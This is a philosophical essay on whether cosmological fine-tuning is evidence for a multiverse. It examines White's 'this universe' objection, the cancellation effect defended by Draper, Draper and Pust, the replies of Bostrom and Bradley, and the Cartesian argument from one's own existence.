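# Does fine-tuning support a multiverse? The analysis of Draper, Draper and Pust

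## The fine-tuning argument and White's objection to it

Fine-tuning is the claim that life is possible only if some physical parameters fall within a very small part of their possible range. The parameters are numbers that physicists can measure but cannot derive from theory, such as the strength of gravity or the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, along with some features of the universe's earliest state. Many physicists and philosophers accept the claim, and some of them think it supports a multiverse. If our universe is one of a great many with different parameters, it is not very surprising that life exists somewhere.

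Critics answer that this inference makes a mistake about probability that gamblers also make. Roger White published this objection in 2000, drawing on a story about dice that Ian Hacking told in 1987. The philosophers Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust defended it in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (2007).

### From fine-tuning to many universes

A common example of fine-tuning is the expansion speed of the early universe. Nick Bostrom writes in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002) that, in the classical big bang model, a very slightly higher speed would have left only an ever-thinner hydrogen gas, with no galaxies. A very slightly lower speed would have made the universe collapse soon after it began. Life presumably needs a speed between the two.

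Draper and colleagues call a parameter "free" if its value does not follow from currently accepted physical theory. On their definition, life requires fine-tuning of a free parameter if, with the other parameters held constant, the values that leave life physically possible make up a very small part of some theoretically possible range that is not chosen arbitrarily.

The review *Fundamental constants* (2024) warns that it is hard to work out which values allow life once we consider more than small departures from the physics we observe. It cites work by Harnik and colleagues (2006) on a universe with no weak nuclear force that might still support life. The philosopher John Leslie thought such distant cases did not matter much. He compared the values that allow life to flies on a wall. If a few flies sit together on an otherwise bare stretch, a bullet that hits one of them needed precise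 aim, even if other parts of the wall are thick with flies. White and most of his critics accept fine-tuning in this local sense and argue about what follows from it.

The rival hypotheses are M, that more than one physical universe exists, and U, that exactly one does. White's version of M says that the number is large. A universe here is roughly a big region of spacetime with little causal connection to any other. Nobody has confirmed M by experiment, as *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) points out, though many components of the theory behind it are well established. So it matters whether the existence of life is evidence for M.

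Evidence supports a hypothesis, in the sense that all these authors use, if it raises the hypothesis's probability relative to background knowledge K, meaning whatever one takes as given. The likelihood ratio measures how much support there is:

P(evidence | M & K) / P(evidence | U & K)

The odds of M after the evidence equal the odds of M before it multiplied by this ratio. The evidence favours M if the ratio is above one, favours U if it is below one, and leaves the odds unchanged if it is exactly one.

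Suppose, for example, that a casino rolled a pair of dice either once tonight or 25 times, and that a visitor learns only that a double six came up at some point. The probability of a double six is 1/36 with one roll, and the probability of at least one in 25 rolls is 1 − (35/36)^25, or just over one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 18 in favour of 25 rolls. A visitor who had put the odds of 25 rolls at 1 to 10 should now put them at about 1.8 to 1.

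The fine-tuning argument has the same form. Accepted physics makes no value of a free parameter more likely than another, so a single universe has only a tiny chance of permitting life. If there are many universes, each with its own settings, the chance that at least one permits life is much greater. The existence of a life-permitting universe therefore favours M over U. Draper and colleagues note that the argument would give M some support even without fine-tuning, so long as some possible settings rule out life. Fine-tuning strengthens that support by making the likelihood ratio enormous.

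### Hacking's dice

In Hacking's story, a gambler walks into a room just as someone is about to roll the dice. An onlooker offers him a bet on whether this is the first roll of the evening or one of many. The gambler slyly asks to see the roll before he decides. It is a double six, and he says, "I think there have been quite a few rolls."

The gambler is wrong to treat the double six as evidence of earlier rolls. The visitor in the casino example knew only that some roll had been a double six, and more rolls make that more probable. The gambler knows that *this* roll was a double six, and the probability of that is 1/36 whether no rolls came before it or a thousand did, so the likelihood ratio is one. Hacking called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy because the ordinary gambler's fallacy goes the other way in time, from a string of bad rolls to the belief that a good one is due.

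Hacking attributed the error to not using the most specific fact one knows, and gave a second example. John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane rages in the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that he drowned either in Lake Ontario or in the Gulf. The hurricane might well be the best explanation of that weaker fact, but it is absurd as an explanation of John's death.

People do reason like the gambler. Oppenheimer and Monin (2009), in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, asked 80 students to imagine passing a man at a casino and to estimate how many times he had rolled before they arrived. Students who read that he rolled three sixes with three dice guessed 34 earlier rolls on average. Those who read of two sixes with two dice guessed about 11, and those who read of two sixes and a three guessed about 3, even though two sixes and a three is less probable than two sixes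 with two dice. The students were responding to how remarkable a roll looked, not to its odds. This doesn't prove that the multiverse argument is fallacious, but it gives some reason to distrust the feeling that a remarkable outcome must be accompanied by many unremarkable ones.

Hacking aimed the charge only at the physicist John Wheeler's theory that universes follow one another in an endless series of bangs and crunches, with new constants each time. He exempted the view that all possible universes exist, because that view entails that a universe like ours exists. Hardly anyone has kept this distinction. Bostrom observes that a long enough Wheeler series makes a universe like ours as close to certain as one likes, so it is hard to see why the reasoning should fail completely for Wheeler's theory but work perfectly if all possible universes exist.

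In 1988 John Leslie, P. J. McGrath and M. A. B. Whitaker each published a reply to Hacking, and all three pointed out that his story lacks an observation selection effect, a feature of a process that limits which of its outcomes anyone can observe. The gambler could have walked in on any roll, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a universe that rules out life. Bostrom repairs the story by making the gambler wait outside until a double six comes up. The gambler is then unlikely to enter the room if the dice are rolled only once and almost certain to enter if they are rolled hundreds of times, so entering gives him reason to believe that there have been many rolls.

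### White's argument

White's version of the charge covers every kind of multiverse, and it comes with a small probability model. Suppose that a big bang can turn out in n equally probable ways, where n is very large, and that just one of the n configurations permits life. Let α be a name for the universe that is in fact ours, a name that sticks to that same universe in every possibility considered, including those in which it is lifeless. K includes the fact that α exists but not the fact that it permits life. Two statements might then serve as the evidence:

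- E: α is life-permitting.
- E*: some universe is life-permitting.

If there are k universes, each misses the life-permitting configuration with probability 1 − 1/n. White assumes that the outcomes are independent, so all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^k. Therefore P(E*) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k, which rises towards one as k grows.

For E the number of universes drops out. α gets one draw from the n configurations, and its chance of drawing the right one is 1/n however many other draws take place elsewhere. Universes, White says, are "like independent rolls of a die". With n set at one million, the figures look like this:

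| Number of universes (k) | P(E) | P(E*) | Likelihood ratio from E, against one universe | Likelihood ratio from E*, against one universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.632 | 1 | about 632,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.993 | 1 | about 993,000 |

The result therefore depends heavily on whether we treat E or E* as the evidence. White argues that we should use E, because we know it and it is stronger than E* (E entails E*, but E* does not entail E). Under the requirement of total evidence, our beliefs should reflect everything we know, so we may not replace E with the weaker E*. Since E has a likelihood ratio of one, the fact that our universe permits life is no evidence for other universes. Draper and colleagues call this the "this universe" objection.

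White supports the requirement with an everyday example. He feels sick today, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. White objects that Adam's drinking would not make White any more likely to feel sick. The other person replies that it would make it more likely that *someone* in the room feels sick, and we know that someone does, because White does. Nobody would accept this as evidence that Adam got drunk, and White thinks we should reject the multiverse argument in the same way. The example is persuasive, but it does not explain why we should use the stronger statement, that White feels sick, instead of the weaker one, that someone does. Draper, Draper and Pust later supplied the exact analysis, and Bostrom denies that E is neutral.

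### Why the selection effect does not help

White still has to answer the replies of 1988, because his model does not specify who is in a position to observe α. He answers them by comparing two cases.

In Case B, which comes from McGrath, Jane takes a nap while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. Someone will wake her if and only if at least one player rolls a double six. She wakes and concludes that there were probably several players. White agrees that she reasons well. Her chance of waking would be 1/36 with one player and just over one half with 25.

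In Case B*, Jane is one of an unknown number of sleepers. Each sleeper has her own partner, who rolls a pair of dice once, and she wakes if and only if that partner rolls a double six. Jane wakes and again concludes that there were probably many players. This time she is mistaken, because her chance of waking was 1/36 whether she and her partner were the only pair or one of a thousand pairs.

Both cases contain the selection effect that Hacking's story lacked, since Jane could not have been awake to observe a failure in either. That effect alone therefore cannot make the inference good. The difference is that only Case B guarantees that Jane wakes if there is a double six anywhere.

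White thinks that our situation is that of Case B*. If we exist, then some universe permits life, but he denies the converse, that if some universe permits life, then we exist. If α had been barren and some other universe hospitable, other creatures might have lived there, but we would not have existed. The converse would hold only if we had been something like disembodied spirits searching the multiverse for a habitable universe.

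Philip Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, changes the Jane example to answer the objection that Jane exists before anyone rolls, whereas we did not exist before our universe did. His Jane learns that she was conceived by IVF, and that the doctor had decided to fertilise the egg only if a roll of two dice came up double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors were doing the same with other eggs. If she knew instead that her doctor had rolled an unknown number of times for *her* egg, she could reasonably infer many rolls. But that would correspond to our universe having had many attempts at its own constants, which a multiverse does not provide.

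The disagreement has since narrowed to whether the converse fails. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, sets out two rival models. Darren Bradley, who defends the multiverse argument, imagines an urn that holds either one ball or two, each as likely to be small as large, with a hole that lets only small balls through. The chance that a small ball comes out is 3/4 with two balls and 1/2 with one, so if it happens, it favours two balls. Klaas Landsman, who sides with White, imagines an unknown number of urns with one ball in each, and an observer who can draw only from a single fixed urn. Drawing a small ball gives her no evidence about how many urns there are. Bradley's model fits if we may reason as though we could have lived in a different universe; otherwise Landsman's does. Friederich suspects that accepted standards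 of rationality may not settle which is right. White's picture of other creatures living in our place is more natural, but it is a claim about what it takes for us to exist, which analogies with dice and urns cannot establish.

Goff is among those who still defend White's objection, and he ties it to current physics. Some critics reply to White that our universe could not have had different constants, since a universe with different constants would have been a different universe. Goff answers them using the multiverse theory that physicists most often use to explain fine-tuning. On that theory, space as a whole inflates forever, while particular regions stop inflating and become "bubble universes". Random processes determine which of the many configurations allowed by string theory each bubble gets. Goff argues that our universe is the region that became our bubble, so it could have had different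 constants and turned out lifeless. He concludes that the number of other regions going through the same process did not affect the odds that this one would support life.

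## Total evidence: the 2007 defence of White and Bostrom's reply

In *Fine-tuning and multiple universes* (2000), White supports the requirement of total evidence only with examples, such as the one about Adam's drinking. Draper and colleagues point out that he never explains why we may ignore the support that E* (some universe permits life) gives to M just because the stronger statement E (α permits life) gives none. They fill this gap with a short theorem of probability.

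### The cancellation effect

Since E entails E*, E is logically equivalent to the conjunction "E* and E". The probability of a conjunction is the probability of one part multiplied by the probability of the other part given the first. Write R(E) for the likelihood ratio of E, and R(E | E*) for the ratio that E has once we add E* to K, which is P(E | E* & M & K) / P(E | E* & U & K). Applying the rule for conjunctions to the top and the bottom of R(E) gives:

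R(E) = R(E*) × R(E | E*)

The likelihood ratio of E equals the likelihood ratio of E* times the likelihood ratio of E given E*. If E is neutral, its likelihood ratio is one, so if E* favours M by a factor of m, the likelihood ratio of E given E* must be 1/m. For someone who already knows E*, learning E therefore counts against M exactly as strongly as E* counted for it. Draper and colleagues call this the cancellation effect.

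Their example compares one universe with two. They keep White's K, which includes the fact that α exists but not that it permits life, and give each universe an independent 1/2 chance of permitting life.

- **E\*:** With one universe, the probability that some universe permits life is 1/2. With two, both fail with probability 1/4, so it is 3/4. The ratio is 3/2 in favour of two universes.
- **E given E\*:** If there is only one universe, it is α, so α must be the one that permits life, and the probability is 1. With two universes there are four equally likely outcomes: both permit life, only α does, only the other does, or neither does. E* rules out "neither", and α permits life in two of the three outcomes that remain, so the probability is 2/3. The ratio is 2/3.

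The product is 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, which agrees with the direct calculation, since α's chance of permitting life is 1/2 either way.

The same thing happens with larger numbers. If one configuration in a million permits life, E* favours a million universes over one by a factor of about 632,000. Given E*, α is certain to permit life if it is the only universe, but has only about a 1.6 in a million chance if it is one of a million. Learning that α permits life therefore favours a single universe by the same factor. Someone who learned E* first and E afterwards should become much more confident of M and then return to where she started.

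### Fred the uranium atom

Neil Manson and Michael Thrush argued in 2003 that White's requirement would also block inferences that are plainly sound. Imagine a kilogram of matter that may contain uranium. The Geiger counter is broken, but an oracle knows the state and name of every uranium atom. After an hour, the oracle reports that just one uranium atom, Fred, decayed. We want to use the half-life of uranium to estimate how many uranium atoms the sample contains. But the presence of other atoms does not make Fred any more likely to decay. If we have to reason from Fred's decay, it seems we cannot even conclude that there is a second uranium atom.

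Draper and colleagues reply that, besides Fred's decay, we learn from the oracle that Fred is in the sample and that no other uranium atom decayed. Fred was no more likely to be in the sample than any other uranium atom, so his presence is much more probable if the sample holds many of them. The absence of other decays is evidence that the sample holds only one atom, but it is weak evidence unless the alternative is an enormous number of atoms, because a uranium atom is very unlikely to decay within a given hour.

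In the identity, the weaker statement is that exactly one uranium atom decayed, and the stronger one adds that it was Fred. Given that exactly one decayed, it is just as likely to be Fred if there are many atoms as if there is one. The last factor is therefore one, so the two statements support the existence of many atoms equally well.

"Exactly one atom decayed" and "Fred was the only atom that decayed" are equally useful for estimating N, the number of atoms in the sample. If each atom has a chance p of decaying within the hour, the probability that exactly one of N atoms decays is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). To get the probability that Fred is the only one that decays, we divide this by the number of uranium atoms that might have been in the sample. That number does not depend on N, so it cancels when we compare one value of N with another.

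To make the story match White's argument, we have to change it in two ways. We must know beforehand that Fred is in the sample, just as K includes α's existence, and the oracle must report only that Fred decayed. As before, the decay of some atom or other is more probable if there are many. But if we already knew that Fred was there, his decay is no evidence that there are other atoms. The revised story therefore supports White, but his argument depends on whether we may take α's existence for granted or should treat it as new evidence, like Fred's presence in the original story.

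Epstein (2016) later attacked the requirement in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*. In one of his examples, you know that the fish in a lake are either mostly large or mostly small. You net a large fish and name her Asha. This seems to be evidence that most of the fish are large, yet you were just as likely to catch Asha if most of them were small. Epstein concludes that we should describe an outcome only in terms that were salient before we observed it, which would allow us to use E* instead of E.

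But you also know that Asha is large, and any particular fish is more likely to be large if most of the fish are. The full evidence therefore gives the right answer. Paul Draper (2020), in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that Epstein's counterexamples are not genuine on at least one natural reading of the requirement. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, also reject Epstein's analysis of the example they find most interesting. The requirement seems to survive these counterexamples, but it does not settle what belongs in K.

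### Bostrom's symmetry argument

Nick Bostrom had already criticised White's argument in "Fine-Tuning in Cosmology", the second chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. Draper and colleagues do not discuss or cite him. Bostrom's example of a gambler who waits outside for a double six was a reply to Hacking, but his main argument against White is about symmetry.

White holds that E* raises the probability of M and that E leaves it unchanged. Since E includes E*, it follows that:

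P(M | E* & E) < P(M | E*)

So if we know that some universe permits life, learning that ours does makes M less probable. To balance this, learning instead that some other universe does would have to make M more probable.

Bostrom thinks this can't be right. He asks why the support for M should depend on which universe turned out to permit life. Treating α differently would make sense only if we knew something special about it, and he cannot see what that would be. We live in α, but we could not unless it permitted life, so our living there is not a further coincidence that needs explaining.

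The inequality derived in the two-universe example is the one Bostrom finds implausible. Schell notes this connection in a footnote to *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (2014). The comparison below is a reconstruction that applies Bostrom's question to the 2007 example. Suppose one universe and two universes are equally probable at the start, and call the possible second universe β.

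| What we learn | Its probability with one universe | Its probability with two universes | Probability of two universes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond K | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| E*: some universe permits life | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| E: α permits life | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| β exists and permits life | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

For someone who knows E*, learning E lowers the probability of two universes from 3/5 to 1/2, and learning that β permits life raises it to 1. Bostrom objected to this pattern, but it arises here because β exists only if there are two universes. Learning anything about β, even that it is barren, therefore shows that there are two. α exists in either case, because K already includes its existence.

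Bostrom's argument therefore gives us reason to question K itself, but doesn't show that White reasons badly from K. We know that α exists because we live in it, and we can live in it only because it permits life. White has to separate these two facts, treating α's existence as background and its permitting life as evidence.

Building on papers that Darren Bradley and Cory Juhl published in 2005, Schell points out that White's conclusion requires α to be equally likely to exist on M and on U. If every possible universe had the same chance of becoming actual, α would be more likely to exist on M, and E would favour M after all. In the two-universe example, α would be twice as likely to exist if there were two universes as if there were one, so the likelihood ratio of E would rise from one to two.

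This way of answering White has a serious problem, because α's existence would then provide all the support for M. That support would be just as strong if every possible universe permitted life, so fine-tuning would be irrelevant. Schell calls this the promiscuity objection. Bostrom also sees the problem, and says that by the same reasoning a universe containing only chaotic light rays would be evidence for M, which seems wrong to him.

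### Physical chance and rational credence

Bostrom also challenges White's reason for thinking E is neutral, which is that universes are like independent rolls of a die. He says that little is known about how universes arise, and that most multiverse models physicists have proposed connect the universes in some way. In Lee Smolin's model, black holes produce new universes that inherit some of the parent universe's properties. In inflationary models, the universes form in a shared background space, so the properties of one give information about that space and indirectly about the others.

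His more general point is that physical chance differs from rational credence, the degree of belief that a person ought to have. Two universes with no causal connection can still be linked in our credences. Suppose that there are three equally probable possibilities, each with one big universe and one small one:

- the big universe is *a* and the small one is *d*;
- the big universe is *b* and the small one is *e*;
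- the big universe is *c* and the small one is *e*.

If you learn that the small universe is *e*, the probability that the big one is *b* or *c* rises from 2/3 to 1, although neither universe affects the other.

Bostrom is right about this, but it weakens White's argument less than he suggests. White needs only the claim that α is equally likely to permit life however many universes there are. Links between the universes' properties cast doubt on that claim only if they also involve the number of universes. For example, if all universes come from one mechanism, E is evidence that the mechanism tends to produce life-permitting universes. But E supports M only if such mechanisms also tend to produce more universes.

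Bostrom also asks how E* could support M if the outcome in one universe gives no information about the outcome in any other. It does so in the two-universe example, where the outcomes are independent but E* still raises the probability of two universes to 3/5, because two attempts are more likely than one to include a success.

### The angel and the messenger

Bostrom's own account gives life a role in the inference. He imagines an angel who knows that God has gone away to create either one universe or many, and who thinks the two about equally likely. A messenger arrives and reports that universe α exists. The angel's conclusion should depend on how the messenger found α.

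The messenger's report is evidence for many universes if he set out to check whether α in particular existed, because α is more likely to exist if there are many. If he looked at whichever universe he came across, the report is no evidence for many, because he was bound to find something. Bostrom thinks neither version matches our position, since we can observe only universes that contain observers. In his preferred version, the messenger looks for a universe with observers and finds α.

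Even then, the report supports M only if observers were not guaranteed. If God had ensured that at least one universe would contain them, the messenger would have had such a universe to report however many there were. If each universe had only a small chance of containing observers, the report favours many universes, because having more universes makes it more likely that at least one contains them.

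According to Bostrom, learning that the universe was α adds no evidence. With more universes, α is more likely to exist, but the messenger is also less likely to pick α from among those with observers, and these effects cancel out. The last factor in the identity is one, as in the original story about Fred. The messenger would have reported whichever inhabited universe he found, just as the oracle would have named whichever atom decayed.

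This account differs in two ways from the view that α's existence provides all the support for a multiverse. First, fine-tuning matters, because it makes observers improbable in any single universe. Second, once there are enough universes to make observers nearly certain somewhere, adding more gives almost no further support. If one universe in a million permits life, five million universes already make life 99.3% probable, so adding more raises that probability by less than 1%.

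But the parable does not refute White. The messenger could have returned with news of a different universe, but White denies that we could have found ourselves in one. Bostrom needs a rule that lets us reason as if we had been picked at random from all observers, and he defends such a rule later in his book. Schell finds that the rule is not enough by itself. If α is certain to exist on both hypotheses, then under the rule, finding ourselves in α counts against M, because we would be less likely to find ourselves in α if there were more universes.

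Bostrom gives a second reason for favouring M, which does not depend on the choice between E and E*. If our universe is fine-tuned, then any single-universe theory that fits the facts probably needs many arbitrary settings. A multiverse theory might be simpler, and scientists generally prefer simpler theories. The cancellation effect does not count against this argument, but the argument works only if physicists can find such a theory.

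### Bradley on selection procedures

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that White and Hacking were wrong to focus on how specific the evidence is. He says they should have focused on how we came to have it, which our total evidence must include. In his urn example, getting a small ball is evidence that the urn holds two balls only because nothing larger fits through the hole. If the hole is big enough for any ball and one comes out at random, the probability that it is small is 1/2 whether the urn holds one ball or two, so getting a small ball supports neither hypothesis.

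These probabilities match those in the two-universe example. The small hole gives the probabilities of E*, which are 3/4 if there are two universes and 1/2 if there is one. The big hole gives those of E, which are 1/2 in both cases. Bradley's general formula also agrees with the example. Suppose that one universe and two are equally probable initially, and that each universe has a probability b of permitting life. If we then find a life-permitting universe by a procedure that can find only such universes, the probability that there is a single universe becomes 1/(3 − b). For b = 1/2 this is 2/5, which leaves 3/5 for two universes.

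Bradley argues that specific evidence can still support many trials. He again uses the example of the sleeper who wakes if anyone rolls a double six. If she names the roll she sees, her evidence is as specific as White could want. Bradley thinks it still supports many rolls, because that particular roll was more likely to happen if there were many, and she could only have woken to see a double six. He thinks the same is true of α. It was more likely to exist if there are many universes, and we could only have observed a universe that permits life.

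He agrees with White about the sleeper who depends on her own partner's roll, but denies that we are in her position. He argues that we might have existed in a different universe if the conditions for our existence had been met there. He adds that M would gain support even if we could not have existed in a different universe. Suppose an experimenter pairs each of a million people with a different possible roll of two dice. If there is to be only one roll, the experimenter brings only the person paired with it to the laboratory. If there are to be a million, the experimenter brings everyone. Each person takes a nap and wakes only if their own roll is a double six. If you find yourself in the laboratory, fall asleep and wake up, you have strong evidence of a million rolls, but you already had that evidence before you fell asleep.

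Bradley accepts that if we could have existed only in α, the evidence for M is that α exists at all, and its permitting life adds nothing. That invites the promiscuity objection again. Schell argues that Bradley's preferred view also faces this objection, because people like us need much more than a universe that permits life. Our existence could then support M just because human beings are improbable, even if most universes permitted life of some kind.

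Both versions of Bradley's argument also require K to leave out the fact that α exists, and even that we exist. Bradley acknowledges this and asks his readers to suspend the belief that they exist for the duration of the paper, which he admits may be disconcerting but considers perfectly coherent.

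## Can one's own existence be evidence for other universes?

Bradley asks his readers to suspend the belief that they exist, which raises the question of whether a person's own existence can be evidence for anything. Draper and colleagues had already discussed this question in 2007, having come to it through an argument for a multiverse that Rodney Holder published in 2002.

### Holder's hundred universes

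Holder supposes that only 100 universes are possible, U1 to U100. The first ten permit life, and ours is U1. In his version of M, all 100 exist. If exactly one exists, each is equally likely to be that one.

The probability that U1 exists is therefore 1 on M and 1/100 on the single-universe hypothesis, a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of M. The weaker statement that some life-permitting universe exists has a ratio of only 10, because any of ten universes would make it true. Holder accepts the requirement of total evidence, so he uses the stronger statement and concludes that White's objection fails.

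Draper and colleagues reply that Holder has changed the question, because he uses the existence of our universe as evidence, whereas White includes it in K. Holder's calculation is open to the promiscuity objection, because the ratio for U1 would still be 100 if all 100 universes permitted life. The existence of a lifeless universe would favour M by the same factor, though nobody could observe it. Draper and colleagues therefore call Holder's argument a cosmological argument, a term philosophers usually use for arguments that infer God's existence from the world's.

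They also doubt that it succeeds as a cosmological argument. Holder says that K contains whatever we take for granted in any situation, such as the rules of logic. Your own existence seems to belong there too. But in Holder's model U1 is the only possible universe that could have produced you, which creates a dilemma:

- If K includes the fact that you exist in some universe, then U1 is certain to exist on both hypotheses.
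- If K includes only the fact that you exist, perhaps outside any universe, then the probability of U1 is the probability that you live in a universe at all. The authors see no reason why this should depend on how many universes there are.

The second half of the dilemma looks weak. Holder's M entails that U1 exists. If there is only one universe and you might be living outside it, that universe might not be U1, so the existence of U1 would still favour M. But few people doubt that they live in a universe, and for them the first half is enough.

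Holder might ask us to judge the probability of U1 as if we did not know that it was ours. The authors doubt that we could. Some possible universes may be exactly alike, so without pointing to our own we could not say which one we meant. Even if we could, the cancellation effect would return. Let K include the fact that I exist in some universe, and consider two statements:

- C1: U1 exists.
- C2: U1 is my universe.

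P(C1 & C2 | M & K) = 1 × 1/100 = 1/100

P(C1 & C2 | U & K) = 1/100 × 1 = 1/100

The probability that U1 exists and is my universe is the same whether all 100 universes exist or only one does. If all 100 exist, U1 certainly exists, but the chance that it is mine is 1/100. If only one exists, it must be mine, but the chance that it is U1 is 1/100. Since only ten of the universes permit life, 1/10 would be a better figure in both cases, but the two probabilities would still be equal.

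### The Cartesian argument

Holder could avoid these problems by removing "I exist" from K. But then his real evidence would seem to be his own existence, not the existence of U1. Draper and colleagues turn this into an argument of its own, which they call Cartesian because Descartes held that he could not doubt his own existence:

- **A.** My existence is more probable if there are many universes than if there is exactly one.
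- **B.** So my existence favours M over U.
- **C.** My existence is at least as probable if there are many universes as if there are none.
- **D.** So my existence is evidence for M.

The argument needs C because M would be false if there were only one universe or if there were no physical universe.

The case for A starts from the idea that a universe with suitable parameters can produce conscious beings. With more universes, we should expect more conscious beings, so any particular possible one, such as me, is more likely to exist. This resembles the Self Indication rule, which favours hypotheses with more observers. Pruss (2023), in *Does my existence by itself confirm a multiverse?*, asks the same question about any two hypotheses that differ in the number of people.

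Some dualists would object that minds are not physical and that no universe can produce one. The authors answer that A requires only some chance that these dualists are wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that universes can produce minds. If they can, more universes make my existence more probable, and if they can't, the number of universes makes no difference. So overall, my existence is still slightly more probable if there are many universes.

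Another objection is that I could have been born in only one possible universe, so adding others does not make my existence more likely. Draper, Draper and Pust answer, as Bradley later did, that my universe is more likely to exist if there are more universes. If Holder's 100 possible universes come into existence at random, the probability that mine exists rises from 1/100 when there is one universe to 1 when there are 100. White avoids this result only by including α's existence in the background knowledge K.

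The this-universe objection does not undermine the Cartesian argument. We do know something stronger than "I exist", namely "I exist and U1 is my universe". But given that I exist, the probability that U1 exists and is mine is the same on both hypotheses, as the calculation with C1 and C2 showed. The extra information therefore does not cancel the support that "I exist" gives to M.

### Certainty and old evidence

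The Cartesian argument assumes that "I exist" can have a probability below one. Draper and colleagues doubt this. They use epistemic probability, the degree of belief that is rational for a person in a given epistemic situation, roughly what she knows and experiences. A rational person must be certain that she exists, so "I exist" has probability one in every epistemic situation, whether M or U is added to what she knows. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and A is false. The same reasoning applies to anything that "I exist" entails, such as "something exists".

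This looks like the familiar problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour described in 1980. Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives the best-known example. When Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers already knew the rate at which Mercury's orbit shifts, yet they counted it as support for the theory. If they were certain of the rate, its probability was one, so it seems it could not have raised the probability of anything.

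To show that their own problem is different, Draper and colleagues distinguish two principles:

- **Q:** A statement is evidence for a person only if she is in an epistemic situation in which its probability is below one.
- **R:** A statement is evidence for a person only if it is logically possible for her to be in such a situation.

Q is clearly false, because it implies that Mercury's orbit was no evidence for general relativity. The usual solutions to the problem of old evidence avoid Q by asking what it was rational for a person to believe before she learned the evidence, or what it would be rational for her to believe if she did not know it. This works for Mercury's orbit, which any astronomer could have been ignorant of, but not for "I exist", because there is no past or imaginary situation in which a rational person is unsure that she exists. Considering a creature unable to grasp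 the thought would not help either, because "I exist" would have no probability at all for that creature, rather than a low one.

So R allows old evidence but rules out Cartesian evidence. Anyone who wants to keep the Cartesian argument has to reject R.

### The firing squad and God's box

One way to attack R is to find a case in which someone's existence is plainly evidence. John Leslie introduced the most popular candidate. In Richard Swinburne's version, twelve expert marksmen each fire twelve shots at a prisoner, and all 144 miss. The prisoner surely has evidence that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to consider it if they had hit him.

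Draper and colleagues agree that the survivor has evidence, but deny that it is "I exist". His evidence could instead be that all 144 shots missed him, or that he exists after the shooting. Neither follows from the fact that he exists at some time, and he could not be certain of either before the shooting, so R allows both as evidence.

They then describe a harder case. God tells you that a closed box contains either a black ball or a white one. A hundred years ago he drew a number from 0 to 100 at random, and put in a black ball if it was 0 or 1 and a white ball otherwise. The probability of white is therefore 99/101. God then adds that if the number had been 0, he would not have created you. Since you exist, it was not 0, and the probability of white rises to 99/100.

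It is tempting to say that your existence raised the probability. But you knew that you existed before God spoke to you. The authors put "I exist" in K and divide the new information into two parts:

- G1: Your existence depended on God not drawing one particular number.
- G2: That number was 0.

G1 makes no difference to the colour of the ball. Before you learn G2, the number that would have prevented your existence could be any of the 101, so P(G2) = 1/101. If the ball is white, God drew a number between 2 and 100. That cannot be the number that would have prevented your existence, because you exist. This leaves 100 candidates, one of which is 0, so P(G2 | white) = 1/100. Bayes's theorem then gives:

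P(white | G2) = P(white) × P(G2 | white) / P(G2) = (99/101 × 1/100) / (1/101) = 99/100

"I exist" helps to fix these probabilities, but only as background. The evidence is G2, which you could easily have failed to know.

Monton had used a similar box a year earlier to defend the opposite view. In his story God draws a number from 1 to 20, which settles both the colour of the ball and whether the universe permits life:

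| Number drawn | Universe | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Not life-permitting | Black |
| 10 | Not life-permitting | White |
| 11 to 19 | Life-permitting | White |
| 20 | Life-permitting | Black |

Ten of the twenty numbers give a white ball, and nine of the ten numbers that give a life-permitting universe also give a white ball. Since our universe permits life, the probability of white should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Monton considers the reply that God's message is the evidence. He answers that the message and the fact that the universe permits life are evidence only together. Someone who had heard the message but did not know that the universe permits life would stay at 0.5.

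That is correct, but a listener who knows that she could exist only in a life-permitting universe cannot be in that position. R is about whether this matters, so the two boxes don't prove R. They do show that someone who accepts R can still reach the right probabilities.

### Pust's fuller argument

Pust (2007), in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation*, develops this into what he calls the strong problem of old evidence. He assumes that evidence for a hypothesis is whatever raises its epistemic probability. "I exist" has probability one for me in every epistemic situation I could occupy, so it cannot raise the probability of anything.

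Some Bayesians would deny that rationality requires certainty about one's own existence. They think it requires only that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which do not require this certainty. Pust answers with a Dutch book argument, which many of them use themselves. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that is guaranteed to lose her money. Anyone less than certain of a logical truth is open to a Dutch book, because she would accept a bet against something that cannot be false. She cannot win a bet against her own existence either, because she has to exist to make it.

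This argument may seem to imply that some reasonable doubts are irrational. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H2O, so a bet against it is bound to lose, yet someone who knows no chemistry is not irrational to doubt it. Pust replies that a Dutch book reveals irrationality only if the person could discover the sure loss by reflection alone. She can discover by reflection that she exists, but she would need to study chemistry to discover that water is H2O.

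Other Bayesians, including James Hawthorne and Marc Lange, use two probability functions. One represents what a person now believes, and the other how strongly evidence supports hypotheses. The second could give "I exist" a probability below one even though each person is certain of it. Pust thinks this solves the ordinary problem of old evidence but not the strong one. If the second function represents beliefs that a rational person could have, it must make "I exist" certain. Otherwise, it no longer fits the idea that evidence would make it rational to become more confident in a hypothesis.

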